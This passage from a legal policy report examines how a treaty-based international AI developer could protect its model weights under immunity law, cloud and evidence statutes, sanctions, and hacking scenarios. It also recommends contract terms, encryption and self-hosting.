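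The warehouse comparison weakens as the provider gains access to the contents. A warehouse owner with a key to every box is still a custodian if the contract forbids opening them, but the AI body then depends on the contract to show that it kept control of the weights. The comparison fails if the provider offers the model to its own customers and shares the income, because it is then using the weights for its own business, like any licensed company.

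| Arrangement | Who can read the weights? | Is the provider a custodian? |
|---|---|---|
| Backup that the AI body encrypts before upload | The AI body | Yes |
| Backup for which the provider holds the key | The AI body and the provider | Probably, if the contract bars the provider from using the files |
| Model running on rented chips | The AI body and whoever controls the machines | Probably, but the case is harder |
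| Model that the provider sells to its own customers | The AI body and the provider | Very unlikely |

Even if the provider is an outsider, the rule on property may still help. If the weights are stored on a rented disk, however, the AI body would have to show that the weights themselves are property.

People who manage international organizations' records have disagreed for years about whether records stored in the cloud remain inviolable. *The Use of Cloud Services for Records Management Purposes in International Organizations* (Sengsavang and Goh, 2017) reports a study by the research project InterPARES Trust, which surveyed 42 people and interviewed 15 between September 2014 and December 2015. Most were archivists, records managers or IT staff at international organizations. Some interviewees believed that records lost their inviolability once they left the organization's custody, while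 others believed that they kept it. The sample was small, only one survey respondent was a lawyer, and the technology has changed a great deal since.

The law has changed less. In a reply to the inspectors published by the United Nations (2020), UN organizations called privileges and immunities in the cloud complex and still uncertain, since nobody had "broadly tested" them across the UN system. The custodian argument is the better one for an ordinary backup, but the AI body would have to ask a judge to accept it without a directly relevant precedent.

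### A production order in State P

Suppose a prosecutor in State P is investigating one of the AI body's engineers for bribery. The prosecutor obtains a production order, which obliges a person or company to hand over specified material, and serves it on the cloud provider. The order covers everything in the AI body's account.

If P is a member and has accepted the convention on privileges, it breaches the convention by making such an order. A company that receives one should tell the court that the data belong to an international organization. The AI body could then ask P's foreign ministry to confirm its status, and the court should withdraw the order. But the company may not know that its customer has immunities, or may prefer not to challenge the police. If it complies, P's police will have the weights despite the breach.

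The AI body may also have trouble being heard in court. Raab-Gray points out that the order is addressed to the provider, so the organization might lack standing, the right to take part in the case. A member that intends to keep its promise should give the AI body standing by statute.

If P is not a member, its courts will probably treat the AI body as an ordinary foreign customer. The AI body could plead customary law, though that argument has weaknesses for a small organization. The provider could argue that the order is too broad, since a bribery case does not require a copy of the model. That might persuade a sensible judge to exclude the weights, but the protection would come from P's criminal procedure, not from inviolability. The AI body should not store unencrypted weights in a non-member state without first signing an agreement with its government.

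P's promises are not enough to protect the files if the provider's parent company is American, because US prosecutors could order the parent to produce files from the data centre in P, even if P has fully honoured the treaty. The AI body would then need protection under American law. If P's law forbade the company to hand the files to a foreign government, the company would have to break one country's law or the other's.

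This is less of a risk for the UN, because nearly every state has promised to respect its immunities. An AI developer with a dozen member states has to check whether the same is true of the state where the disks are, the state where the provider has its headquarters and the states of the subcontractors. Raab-Gray advises organizations without universal immunity to choose providers and storage sites only in states that have granted them immunity, which excludes a good part of the market.

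### The CLOUD Act

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider within reach of the American courts must produce data in its "possession, custody or control" wherever the data are. The Act grew out of a dispute that began in December 2013, when federal agents obtained a warrant for a customer's emails and Microsoft refused to hand over those it stored in its Irish data centre. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, and Congress passed the Act before the Supreme Court could decide the case.

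The Act does not define those words, and Raab-Gray thought in 2024 that it was not yet clear how courts would interpret them. A parent company that can log in to its subsidiary's servers almost certainly has control. A parent that cannot access the subsidiary's systems has a better argument that it lacks control, and some providers now sell "sovereign" clouds designed this way. The AI body should ask such a provider who can push software updates, since someone who can change the software can usually access the files.

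Raab-Gray found nothing in the Act that exempts humanitarian organizations' data, and the Act has no exception for international organizations either. But it does not repeal the immunities in other US laws. If the president had designated the AI body under the US immunities statute, its lawyers could argue that a warrant for its archives was invalid, whether agents served it on the body or its provider. They would have little legal basis for that argument without a designation.

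An American court can make this worse by forbidding the provider to tell its customer about the order, because the AI body might then never learn of the order and so could not object to it. The Justice Department advises prosecutors to request data directly from the customer where this is practical and would not harm the investigation. This guidance is sensible, but the AI body could not enforce it, and a prosecutor who suspected the AI body's management would have a reason to ignore it.

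The Act gives the provider, not the customer, a special procedure for objecting. The provider has 14 days to ask the court to cancel or change the order. It may do so only if the customer is foreign and lives abroad, and if compliance might also break the law of a country that has a suitable data agreement with the United States. Raab-Gray knew of two such agreements in 2024, with Britain and Australia. If P had no such agreement, the provider could still ask the court to take P's interests into account, but the court would have more freedom to refuse.

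These agreements also increase the number of states that can obtain the weights. Under Britain's agreement, British investigators can send an order for data directly to an American provider in cases of serious crime. If the AI body stored its backup with an American company in State P, Britain could send the company a demand for it, even though the body had no files or staff in Britain and no treaty with it.

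American intelligence agencies have separate powers under surveillance law. As Raab-Gray describes it, the law lets the government, with a special court's approval, require providers to disclose the communications of particular foreigners abroad. This power applies more naturally to user logs than to weights, because a conversation with a model is more like a communication than a file of numbers is. Governments will probably be interested in what users ask a model that runs in an American cloud.

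### The EU's e-evidence regulation

The EU's e-evidence regulation has applied in full since 18 August 2026. It allows authorities in one EU country to order a provider with an office or legal representative in another to hand over data. A judge or court must issue or approve an order for content, which would include weights, and the suspected crime must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The provider usually has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency.

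Unlike the CLOUD Act, the regulation deals with immunities directly. Authorities may not issue an order for content if they find that an immunity under the law of the provider's country protects it, and the authorities in that country can refuse to enforce an order on the same ground. The provider's country is the one where the provider has the office or representative that receives such orders, even if the data is stored elsewhere. If P is in the EU but the provider receives orders in a country that never joined the AI body, P's promise may not block an order.

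These safeguards work only if somebody notices a possible immunity. Investigators who request content must notify the provider's country unless they have reason to believe that the crime took place in their own country and that the person whose data they want lives there. That exception would cover many requests for user logs. The provider must warn the authorities if it sees a possible immunity, but under the regulation it judges only from the information in the order. If the order identified the account by a number, the provider's staff would have little evidence of an immunity.

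Under the regulation, when a company stores personal data on behalf of another organization, investigators should normally send the order to that organization. They may send it to the storage company instead if they cannot identify the organization or if contacting the organization might harm the investigation. The storage company must then tell the organization, unless the investigators ask it not to.

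The AI body could also benefit from the rule that, if a provider stores data for a public authority, only investigators in the country where that authority is located may order the provider to produce the data. The body could claim to be a public authority located in State H. If accepted, this claim would block orders from every other EU country. A court might reply that the drafters had ministries and town halls in mind, but the argument is still respectable because an AI developer that states create and fund has more in common with a public body than with a company.

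| Point | CLOUD Act | E-evidence regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity of an international organization | No exception in the Act; other American laws may help | A reason to refuse, if the law of the provider's country grants it |
| Secrecy | A court can forbid the provider to tell the customer | The investigators can ask the provider not to tell the customer |
| Who can object before the handover | The provider, on narrow grounds | The provider and the authorities in its country |
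| Duty to decrypt | None | None |

People whose data the investigators obtained can challenge an order under the regulation in the courts of the country that issued it. This would usually be too late for the AI body, because the investigators would already have a copy of the weights.

### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

A provider can also harm an organization by cutting off service, even if it shows the organization's files to no one. In February 2025, President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, and the United States applied them to the Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May, the Associated Press reported, citing Court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

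Microsoft said instead that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the Court, and that it had been in contact with the Court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official being disconnected. The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested, since a company can disconnect one person and keep serving the institution. They leave open who decided to disconnect the official, but in either case the official lost an email account because of US sanctions.

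The Court began to look for alternatives. In October 2025, the German press reported that the Court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a German state-owned company. By September 2026, the Court had decided to stop using all information systems from companies under American jurisdiction, according to *Больше никакой Америки* (2026) in the Russian trade publication CNews. Later that month, Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) reported that Microsoft had stopped working with the Court because of American sanctions.

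On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the Court itself. Quell (2026) reports in *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* that the measures cut it off from American technology companies and gave American businesses six months to wind down their dealings with it. The Treasury issued four licences the same day to soften the measures. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) describes one that permits activities needed to keep the Court running for 180 days and another that covers information technology services.

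The technology licence may turn out to matter most. According to Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), which cites a Dutch newspaper, the licence allows American firms to continue supplying, developing and maintaining the Court's business software, and it has no end date. The Court may therefore be able to keep its American suppliers, if they still want its business. But the licence comes from a government that has promised to cripple the Court and can withdraw the permission.

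All of this can happen without anyone entering the Court's premises or reading its archives. The Netherlands, which owes the Court inviolability, opposed the sanctions. The companies owe the Court only what their contracts and ordinary law require, because a promise by states not to interfere does not oblige a business to keep serving a customer. The Court could accuse the United States of interfering with its property, but the United States never joined the Court. The Court would therefore have to rely on customary law, and the United States is especially unlikely to accept that argument.

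Avoiding American companies does not fully solve the problem. CNews's *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026) reports that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the Court before the October sanctions because it feared they were coming. A small European company may have American customers, American software and a bank that deals in dollars. It can lose all of these by serving one sanctioned client, and few managers would take that risk for a single contract.

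The EU's blocking statute, a law against such pressure, forbids European companies to comply with foreign sanctions that the EU has listed. Quell reports that the Dutch foreign minister called using it for the Court the "nuclear option". The statute might not keep the services running. In a 2021 case about Deutsche Telekom and an Iranian bank, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a company may end a contract without giving reasons, though it may later have to prove that sanctions were not the reason. The judges also allowed for exceptions when continuing would cost the company too much.

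Sanctions would also threaten the AI body's access to its weights. The October measures froze all the Court's property "in the possession or control of U.S. persons" and required its holders to report it, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), a blog on American sanctions. If the United States imposed the same measures on the AI body, an American cloud company holding the backup might refuse to release it without a licence. It would be awkward for the AI body to object that a file is not property, because it would already have argued that files are property to protect the weights from search.

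It is also unclear whether a licence like the Court's would help. The Treasury's title for it, which Mr. Sanctions reproduces, refers to "Telecommunications and Enterprise Software". Those words describe an email system much better than they describe renting thousands of chips to run an advanced AI model. A government that had placed sanctions on an AI developer would probably want to stop such rentals.

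### Contract clauses and notice

The cheapest remedy is a better contract with the provider. Sengsavang and Goh recommend that the contract name the organization as owner of the data, list the territories where the provider may store and process them, and state which countries' authorities might gain access. It should also preserve the organization's immunities, give the organization the access logs for its files, and let the organization end the contract if the provider changes subcontractors. Raab-Gray adds that when an authority asks for data, the provider should at least tell it that the data may be subject to privileges and immunities.

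The AI body should also seek terms requiring the provider to refuse voluntary requests, refer the authorities to the AI body, and contest any order that the law allows it to contest. The provider should have to notify the AI body of any request or order at once or, if a court forbids this, as soon as the ban ends. These terms are useful because many authorities will approach the AI body instead if the provider points out that this is easier. The clause naming the AI body as owner would also support the argument that the provider is only a custodian.

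But a contract cannot override a court order, and a company that faces heavy fines will usually obey the order. Large providers may also not agree to the terms. UN organizations told the inspectors that some providers were hard to negotiate with over audits, liability and the process for asserting immunity. An AI developer spending billions on computing would have more leverage than an agency buying email accounts.

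Organizations can also bargain together. The UN World Tourism Organization moved its files to a Microsoft service under licences supplied by the UN's computing centre, and it reported that the service covered its immunities on the same conditions as for other UN bodies. A new AI organization outside the UN would probably not qualify for those licences, but its member governments are large cloud customers and could insist on the same terms for it.

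The InterPARES survey suggests that organizations did not always manage their use of the cloud carefully. Although 81% of respondents saw a risk to inviolability as a barrier to using the cloud, only 40% said their organization had a policy on giving data to third parties. IT departments mostly led the decision to adopt a service, but some units bought their own without asking anyone. One interviewee said colleagues had put Dropbox and Google Drive on their office computers. These figures are a decade old, but an engineer in a hurry could still copy a checkpoint to a personal account, which the AI body's main contract would not cover.

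### Keys in the AI body's hands

Encryption before upload protects a backup of the weights better than any contract with the provider. If State P orders the provider to produce the files, the provider can hand over everything it has and P will still be unable to run the model. Neither the CLOUD Act nor the e-evidence regulation obliges a provider to decrypt data, and without the key the provider could not decrypt these files anyway.

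Holding the key also solves the problem of secret orders, because anyone who wants readable weights has to ask the AI body for them. The AI body then knows about the demand and can plead immunity in its own name. State P could order the AI body to surrender the key, but the key is a short document that the AI body keeps in inviolable premises in State H. The law of inviolability is strongest for documents kept in such premises.

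The AI body has to keep the encryption key safe, because the backup would be useless if a fire destroyed both the data hall and the only copy of the key. It should keep a second copy in another member state, perhaps split between two officials so that neither can use it alone. It should also assume that anyone who obtains the encrypted file will keep it and try to break the encryption later. The model may be obsolete by then, but the AI body should not rely on that.

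Encryption does not stop a cloud provider from closing the account. The UN's inspectors advised every organization to prepare an exit plan for each critical cloud service, partly because providers' incompatible systems make it hard to move. A backup is easy to move as long as another copy exists. The AI body should therefore keep at least two backups, with companies that do not share a parent company or a home government.

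### Chips that shield data in use

Running the model in a rented data centre is harder to make safe. Some newer processors and AI chips offer confidential computing, which encrypts data as they leave the chip and decrypts them only inside a protected area that the provider's administrators and software cannot read. The AI body would release the key to its weights only after checking a signed report from the chip showing that it is genuine and is running the expected software.

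This protects against a curious administrator or a prosecutor who orders the company to copy a server's memory. It is weaker against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025 researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract secrets from protected Intel and AMD processors. A cloud company has physical access to the machines in its building, and State P's police can get it with a warrant.

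The AI body would also have to trust the chip maker, whose keys authenticate the signed report. Most of the leading makers are American, so the AI body would move its dependence from one American company to another. The provider could also still stop a shielded chip by cutting its power.

### Running its own machines

The AI body can avoid most of these problems by running the model on its own computers in its own premises. A government that wants the weights must then deal with the AI body itself, and in a member state the rules on premises, archives and property all apply. The AI body also has no provider that could close its account. The main drawback is cost, but an organization that plans to spend billions on training can afford a building, and after a few years of heavy use, owning the computers might cost less than renting them.

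Self-hosting can be less safe in other respects. The UN's inspectors noted that a cloud can be better for agencies working in dangerous places, and large providers employ more security staff than most international organizations do. Hackers could steal the weights from a badly run data hall in State H even if the hall were fully immune from police action. A self-hosting AI body would also still depend on suppliers for new chips, spare parts and software updates, which sanctions can stop.

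A middle course is for several organizations to share a computing centre that they control. The UN has one, UNICC, which promotes its private cloud for an agency's more sensitive data. Members of the AI body could set up a similar centre with other treaty organizations, but it would need its own immunities and very strict separation between its users. It would suit logs and staff records better than weights, which too many people would have a reason to steal.

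The AI body should store the weights themselves on commercial clouds only as backups that it encrypts before uploading, and should run the model only on machines it owns in member states. If it has to rent chips in its early years, it should use them for models whose loss it could survive.

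## Hacking, and what follows a breach

An AI body that runs its own machines doesn't depend on a cloud company, but someone could still break in over a network and copy the weights. Such attempts seem to be getting more common. Raab-Gray and Marelli cite the UN's computing centre, which reported 170% more "malicious activities of interest" against its partner organizations in 2023 than in 2022.

Only a hack by a state, or by people working for one, can breach inviolability.

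### Four grounds for calling a hack a breach

In their Lieber Institute article, Buchan and Tsagourias identify four protections in the General Convention that a hacking state may breach. The table applies them to a state that copies the weights remotely, assuming the AI body is protected by the same wording.

| Protection | Why remote copying may breach it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | A network that runs on machines inside the building is part of the premises, so breaking into it is an intrusion without consent | Does not cover machines elsewhere, such as the backup in State P |
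| Property and assets | Copying the file is a search or another form of interference | The state may deny that data can be property |
| Archives and documents | Copying a protected document is interference, wherever the document is | The state may deny that weights are documents |
| Correspondence | Intercepting the weights on their way to a backup is like opening a diplomatic bag | Covers only files in transit, which should carry a sign of who sent them |

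Inviolability of premises is the most useful ground for protecting the data hall, because the AI body would not have to prove how weights should be legally classified. But a court would have to accept that someone can intrude on a building by hacking its systems from another country. A state could object that the drafters of the 1946 convention had only physical entry in mind.

The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide to how existing international law applies to hacking, supports the broader reading. Jensen (2018), in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*, explains that a cyber defence centre in Estonia hosted the project after a major attack on the country in 2007, and that it was meant to present the views of a group of experts. Rule 39 extends the inviolability of an embassy or consulate to the computers inside it, and Rule 41 protects electronic archives and correspondence. According to Raab-Gray and Marelli,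 the Manual protects archives from cyber espionage, among other things, and bars both the host state and third states from intercepting an embassy's messages in transit.

These rules are good evidence of what informed lawyers think, but no state has to follow them. They also concern embassies and consulates, so the AI body could use them only by analogy.

### The argument that everyone spies

A state accused of hacking the AI body might answer that international law does not prohibit espionage. Under Rule 32 of the Tallinn Manual, peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, but the method a state uses may be.

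States have spied on international organizations, or tried to. The United States hosts the UN's headquarters, and in 2013 Der Spiegel reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had broken the encryption on the UN's video conferences the year before. In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers in The Hague with hacking equipment in a car next to the headquarters of the OPCW, the chemical weapons organization. Russia is a member of the OPCW. Also in 2018, Le Monde reported that computers in the African Union's headquarters, which China had built, had sent their contents to Shanghai every night for five years. China, which is not a member of the African Union, denied it.

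This record of spying does not excuse a state that has promised inviolability. According to CCDCOE, states must still respect embassy archives, however common spying is. Where the general law has a gap, states can agree to stricter rules, and a treaty that makes archives inviolable is such an agreement.

The record matters more for a state that has promised nothing, because customary law depends partly on what states do. If states regularly hack international organizations, State N can argue that no custom forbids it. The AI body could reply that governments rarely defend this kind of spying as lawful when someone exposes it. After the Spiegel report, the UN said Washington had given assurances that it was not monitoring UN communications and would not in the future. Those assurances may show respect for a rule, but governments also deny lawful conduct that would embarrass them.

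### Hacks by State H, State M and State N

State H has the best opportunity to hack the AI body, since the cables leaving the data hall cross its territory. It is also bound by the most treaties, and all four grounds apply to it. H might argue that it left the model running, but Slovenia made a similar argument about its seizure of central bank files and lost.

State M could argue that its promises apply only on its own territory. The UN Charter, for example, grants the UN its privileges "in the territory of each of its Members", and the states that drafted such texts were worried about their own police and courts. But the General Convention protects archives and property "wherever located", which is hard to reconcile with a duty that stops at M's border. Dikker Hupkes writes that all member states must ensure an organization's inviolability, although the host has the primary duty to protect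 it. The AI body could avoid the argument if its convention on privileges forbade members to interfere with its systems from anywhere.

M also owes the AI body good faith. In a 2022 work longer than their 2021 Lieber Institute article, Buchan and Tsagourias consider how hacking affects duties of loyalty and cooperation and the duty not to abuse rights. These duties are vague, but they do not depend on whether weights are documents or property, so a member that pays for a model and then steals it is plainly disloyal.

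The case against State N is the weakest. Buchan and Tsagourias conclude that hacking by non-members is unlawful because the organization's privileges are part of customary law and of its legal personality. But CCDCOE's *Scenario 04*, a legal analysis of a fictional attack on an organization's regional office, says that no general rule specifically prohibits interference with an international organization's computers. It therefore looks for a particular obligation that the state owes to the organization, and N has accepted none.

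State H might have a better claim than the AI body does, because hacking a computer in H may violate H's sovereignty. If N hacked the backup instead, the claim would belong to State P. But states disagree about whether secretly copying a file violates sovereignty if it damages nothing. Some experts from the Tallinn project would require harmful effects on the state's territory, while the African Union said in 2024 that unauthorized access is enough. H and P could also drop their claims in exchange for something they want from N. The headquarters agreement could require H to pursue such a claim if the AI body asks, though few governments would give up that much control over their foreign policy.

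### The UN, the Red Cross and the International Criminal Court

In January 2020 The New Humanitarian, a news organization, reported that hackers had broken into dozens of UN servers in Geneva and Vienna the previous summer, including some at the UN's human rights office. It estimated that they took about 400 gigabytes of data, a fourteenth of the size of the AI body's weights. The UN had not told most of its staff about the breach. It named no culprit and made no public claim against a state, and its immunity meant that no national regulator could penalize it for not disclosing the breach.

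In January 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) announced that hackers had reached personal data on more than 515,000 people, many of them separated from their families by war or disaster. The hackers had been inside its systems for 70 days. The ICRC said the attack was aimed at its own servers, but it did not say who was responsible. It appealed to the hackers not to share or sell the data. After the breach, EU Cyber Direct's *Personal data and international organisations hacks off* called for restraint in attacks on international organizations, but such a call is not a legal remedy.

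The International Criminal Court detected an intrusion in September 2023. A month later it said the attack was targeted, sophisticated and intended for espionage, but that it could not yet confirm who was behind it. The Dutch police opened a criminal investigation. In June 2025 the Court announced that it had contained a second sophisticated attack, again without naming a suspect.

In all three cases the organization announced or confirmed the breach without publicly accusing a state, so inviolability was never tested. An organization cannot bring a claim without knowing who hacked it, and even if it knows, it may not want to reveal how it found out. The AI body should expect the same difficulty if its weights are stolen over a network, and it might spend months working out whether to complain to H, M or N.

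### Whether State H must defend the network

The UN maintains that states, and host countries in particular, must protect organizations from attacks "whether in the physical or in the digital sphere", as Raab-Gray and Marelli report. It has not said what measures this requires.

Most headquarters agreements give little help against hacking. Dikker Hupkes found that only 11 of the 32 international organizations in the Netherlands in 2009 had an express clause on protection, and those clauses concern physical premises. Europol's clause obliges the Dutch authorities to exercise due diligence against people who try to get in or who cause disturbances nearby. Dikker Hupkes notes that a literal reading would leave out a rocket launcher attack by people who do not intend to enter, and he rejects that reading because it would defeat the purpose of the agreement. The same reasoning would cover a hacker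 working remotely. The International Criminal Court's clause is a better model because it requires "all effective and adequate measures" for the Court's security and does not limit the kind of threat.

Dikker Hupkes thinks every host must respond to a threat that has appeared or is imminent, but must prevent threats from arising only if its agreement with the organization provides for protection. This distinction works reasonably well for a riot, because police who arrive after it starts can still save the building. But a hacker with a fast connection can copy the weights in little more than an hour, so the AI body needs the preventive duty written into its agreement.

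The duty is also one of effort, so H does not breach it just because an attack succeeds. In CCDCOE's hypothetical case, a foreign government's security team warns the host that hackers are inside an organization's network, and the host does nothing. Days later, malicious software destroys the organization's data. The analysts think the host probably broke its promise of "all practicable assistance". But they say the warning alone did not prove that the host knew of the danger, because the host might need several days or longer to check the report. That delay is reasonable for a busy government, but H could then meet its obligation while the weights left the country.

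The OPCW case shows that a determined host can stop a hack. The Dutch expelled the four Russian officers before they got into the network, and the EU sanctioned the officers in 2020. Like Europol's agreement, the OPCW's has a due diligence clause that doesn't mention networks, but the Dutch had their own reasons to stop foreign spies in The Hague.

### Protection that involves watching

To catch a hacker inside the AI body's network, State H's security service would want to monitor the traffic entering and leaving the data hall. But it could use the same equipment to spy on the AI body, since even encrypted traffic reveals when a large file moves and where it goes.

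H has a fair argument for some monitoring. Dikker Hupkes considers a host's intelligence agencies "most likely indispensable" for planning the protection of organizations, and H probably knows more about State N's hackers than the AI body does. Raab-Gray and Marelli quote an earlier article in which Marelli made the same point about host states generally but warned that an organization could come to rely too much on its host and lose its independence.

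Buchan and Tsagourias's comparison of emails with diplomatic bags would allow software that detects malicious messages from the outside, but not software that reveals their contents. This is only a partial solution for weights, because features of the traffic that are visible from the outside can also be revealing.

A better arrangement is for information to flow mainly from H to the AI body. H would watch the hackers, on its own networks and abroad, and send the AI body warnings and technical signs to look for. The AI body would run the monitoring equipment inside the hall and decide which alerts to pass back. The ICRC's agreement with Luxembourg takes part of this approach by requiring the host to report threats it knows about and leaving the exchange of information to a separate procedure.

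Refusing closer monitoring could weaken the AI body's claim against its host after a theft. Dikker Hupkes thinks a host is not in breach for omitting a particular measure if the organization has said it does not want it. The host could therefore keep a copy of the refusal and produce it in its defense.

### Protest, evidence and suspension

A protest is easy to make, and the AI body should make one as soon as it discovers a breach. It should also announce that nobody authorized the copy. Under the British rulings on leaked documents, a later buyer would then find it hard to claim to have thought the sale was legitimate.

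Excluding stolen files from court proceedings protects logs more than weights. If State H's police obtained a user's conversations by hacking and prosecutors relied on them at trial, the AI body could ask the judge to exclude them. Exclusion helps less with stolen weights because a state that steals them usually wants to run the model, which it can do without going to court.

Arbitration is available only against a state that has agreed to it. The headquarters agreement would normally provide for arbitration with H, and the convention on privileges could provide for it with M. N would have to consent after the theft, which is hard to imagine. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states, so a member would have to sue on the AI body's behalf, and could do so only if the Court had jurisdiction over the other state.

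The AI body may also be able to pressure the offending state by suspending something it owes that state, such as access to its newest model. Lawyers call this a countermeasure when it would otherwise break the law. CCDCOE notes that some experts doubt whether international organizations may take countermeasures, but it sides with those who think they can. The organization must normally first demand that the breach stop, announce what it intends to do and offer to negotiate. The measure must be proportionate and must end once the state has remedied the breach. A countermeasure against a member must also be consistent with the organization's rules, and is allowed only if there is no other suitable way to get the member to comply.

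The founding treaty could avoid most of these conditions by allowing the AI body to suspend access for any member that copies weights without permission. Members would then have agreed to the suspension in advance, so it would not need a separate legal justification.

Dikker Hupkes argues that State H could not withdraw protection as a countermeasure even if it accused the AI body of breaking the headquarters agreement, because states may not take countermeasures against an embassy's inviolability and the same reasoning applies to organizations.

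### The Slovenian files from 2016 to 2020

A legal remedy can take a long time, as the case of the files that Slovenian police took from the country's central bank shows. The dates in the case come from the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union.

| Date | What happened | Time since the seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2016 | Police take the files, and the president of the European Central Bank (ECB) protests | Same day |
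| 27 July 2016 | The prosecutor calls the ECB's proposal for identifying protected files interference in the investigation | 3 weeks |
| 11 October 2016 | Slovenia's Supreme Court dismisses the ECB's appeal | 3 months |
| 17 November to 15 December 2016 | The authorities copy the electronic files while an ECB representative watches and objects | 4 to 5 months |
| 13 June 2018 | The prosecutor says the police have finished examining the files | 23 months |
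| 16 April 2019 | The European Commission sues Slovenia | 33 months |
| 17 December 2020 | The Court finds that Slovenia broke EU law | 53 months |

The ECB tried to stop the copying. It asked a court in Ljubljana for an urgent order on 16 November 2016, the day before the work was due to start, and the court refused the next day. The ECB then complained to Slovenia's Constitutional Court, which took 15 months to decide that the ECB could not claim the rights it was relying on.

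Slovenia was fairly restrained. In August 2016 the prosecutor told the police not to examine the files until he had decided how to cooperate with the ECB, and he later let the ECB watch the copying. The ECB caused some of the delay itself, because after a meeting in June 2017 it took eight months to propose criteria for identifying its documents. The Court found its explanation for this unconvincing. The ECB also had advantages that the AI body might lack, including a court with power over the state and a Commission willing to sue.

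The Court said Slovenia had a duty to undo the unlawful effects of the seizure, but in the judgment itself it only declared the breach and ordered Slovenia to pay the costs. At the hearing in June 2020, almost four years after the search, the authorities still had the documents.

A delay of 53 months would make the ruling almost useless for model weights. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, has not existed that long. By the time of the judgment, the stolen model would be obsolete, and whoever took it would have had it while it was most useful.

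In December 2013 Australian agents seized documents from a lawyer who was advising Timor-Leste in a dispute with Australia. Only three months later, the International Court of Justice ordered Australia to keep them sealed until further notice. The AI body's headquarters agreement should include a similar rule that takes effect without a hearing. If the body objects to a seizure, the authorities should have to seal the disks at once and hand them, unread, to a neutral custodian until a tribunal decides. This would work for a police raid but not for a hack, because there would be no seized disk to seal and the body might not know about the theft for months.

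### Return and deletion

Returning a seized file normally gives it back to the owner and takes it away from the state. For hacked weights, only taking them away from the state matters, and a return cannot guarantee that, because State H could hand over a drive and keep another copy.

Deletion has the same problem, because inspectors can confirm that a particular disk is empty but cannot search every disk a government owns. The AI body might recognize the stolen model from its answers if H used it to offer a public service, but if an intelligence agency ran it in secret, outsiders might never find out. An order to delete is still worth having, because officials who ignore it take a personal risk and one of them may eventually reveal the violation.

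The AI body cannot disable a stolen model the way an organization can change stolen passwords. Money is a more realistic remedy. A tribunal would struggle to calculate the loss, since the AI body still has its model and has lost only exclusive use of it. The members could therefore agree in advance on a sum, perhaps based on the cost of the training run, that any state found to have copied the weights must pay. That might deter M, because the payment would be large enough to affect its budget.

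### What technical security adds

In 2024, the American research institute RAND published a five-level scale for the security of model weights, based on which attackers a developer should be able to stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 should stop the ordinary operations of leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

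Inviolability adds little at the first three levels, because the attackers are not states. It matters more at levels 4 and 5, which are the hardest to reach. RAND thought that protecting weights from the most capable states would take much more investment over several years and would probably require help from national security agencies. For the AI body, those agencies would belong to State H or another member, so it would again have to accept protection from a government that may want the weights. The scale also predates the 2026 tests in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems, so attackers at each level can probably do more now.

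The law works best against states that act openly. A prosecutor in State H with a warrant will usually stop if a court rules that the weights are inviolable, and M has a reputation to protect among the other members. Court rulings and concern for reputation do little to deter a hacker in State N.

The law can also protect the security measures themselves. The General Convention gives the UN the right to use codes. If the AI body were given the same right, it could object to State H banning strong encryption or demanding a way around it.

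RAND also recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely controlled systems. This has a legal benefit too, because each new location may involve another state with its own promises. The AI body could also limit the speed of the data hall's outgoing connection, since answers to users are mostly text and need little capacity. At 100 megabits per second, a hundredth of the speed of a fast office line, the full weights would take more than five days to leave the building, giving the AI body a much better chance of noticing.

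## Agreements written to protect data

Most treaties that an AI developer could use as a template protect buildings and papers, so lawyers have to argue that they also cover files on a server. Since 2017 Luxembourg has signed agreements with Estonia, Monaco and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that deal directly with data and data centres. The Estonian and ICRC texts do not mention AI, but they are the closest precedents for the AI body.

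### Estonia's data embassy

In 2007 a wave of cyberattacks knocked out Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites. Estonia later decided to keep its most important databases abroad as well as at home, so that the state could keep working if it lost its domestic computers. It chose Luxembourg partly for its state-owned data centres, according to Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the “data embassy” concept*. These met the Tier 4 standard, which means they keep running through any unplanned fault, and Estonia had nothing equivalent. The result became known as a data embassy, a data centre in one state that holds another state's data under treaty protection similar to an embassy's.

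The two prime ministers signed the agreement on 20 June 2017. Its text appears in Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy of* (2017), the Luxembourg bill to approve it. The agreement makes a dedicated space in a data centre inviolable, and no Luxembourg official may enter without approval from Estonia's authorized representative. It presumes approval in a fire or other emergency that requires immediate protective measures and could endanger safety. Unlike Europol's agreement with the Netherlands, it does not require the authorities to try to call first.

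All data and information systems that Estonia stores in the space count as its archives, so they are protected whether or not a file of numbers is a document. Estonia's servers and software licences are immune from every form of legal process.

Luxembourg must also provide the space in full working condition, for a rent that the two governments agree on separately. It must protect the space as well as it protects itself, and the government told parliament that this meant meeting NATO's standards for physical security. If an event beyond the parties' control interrupts communications, the data centre gets the same priority as an embassy. In return, Estonia may not use the space in a way that conflicts with the agreement's purpose or with international law.

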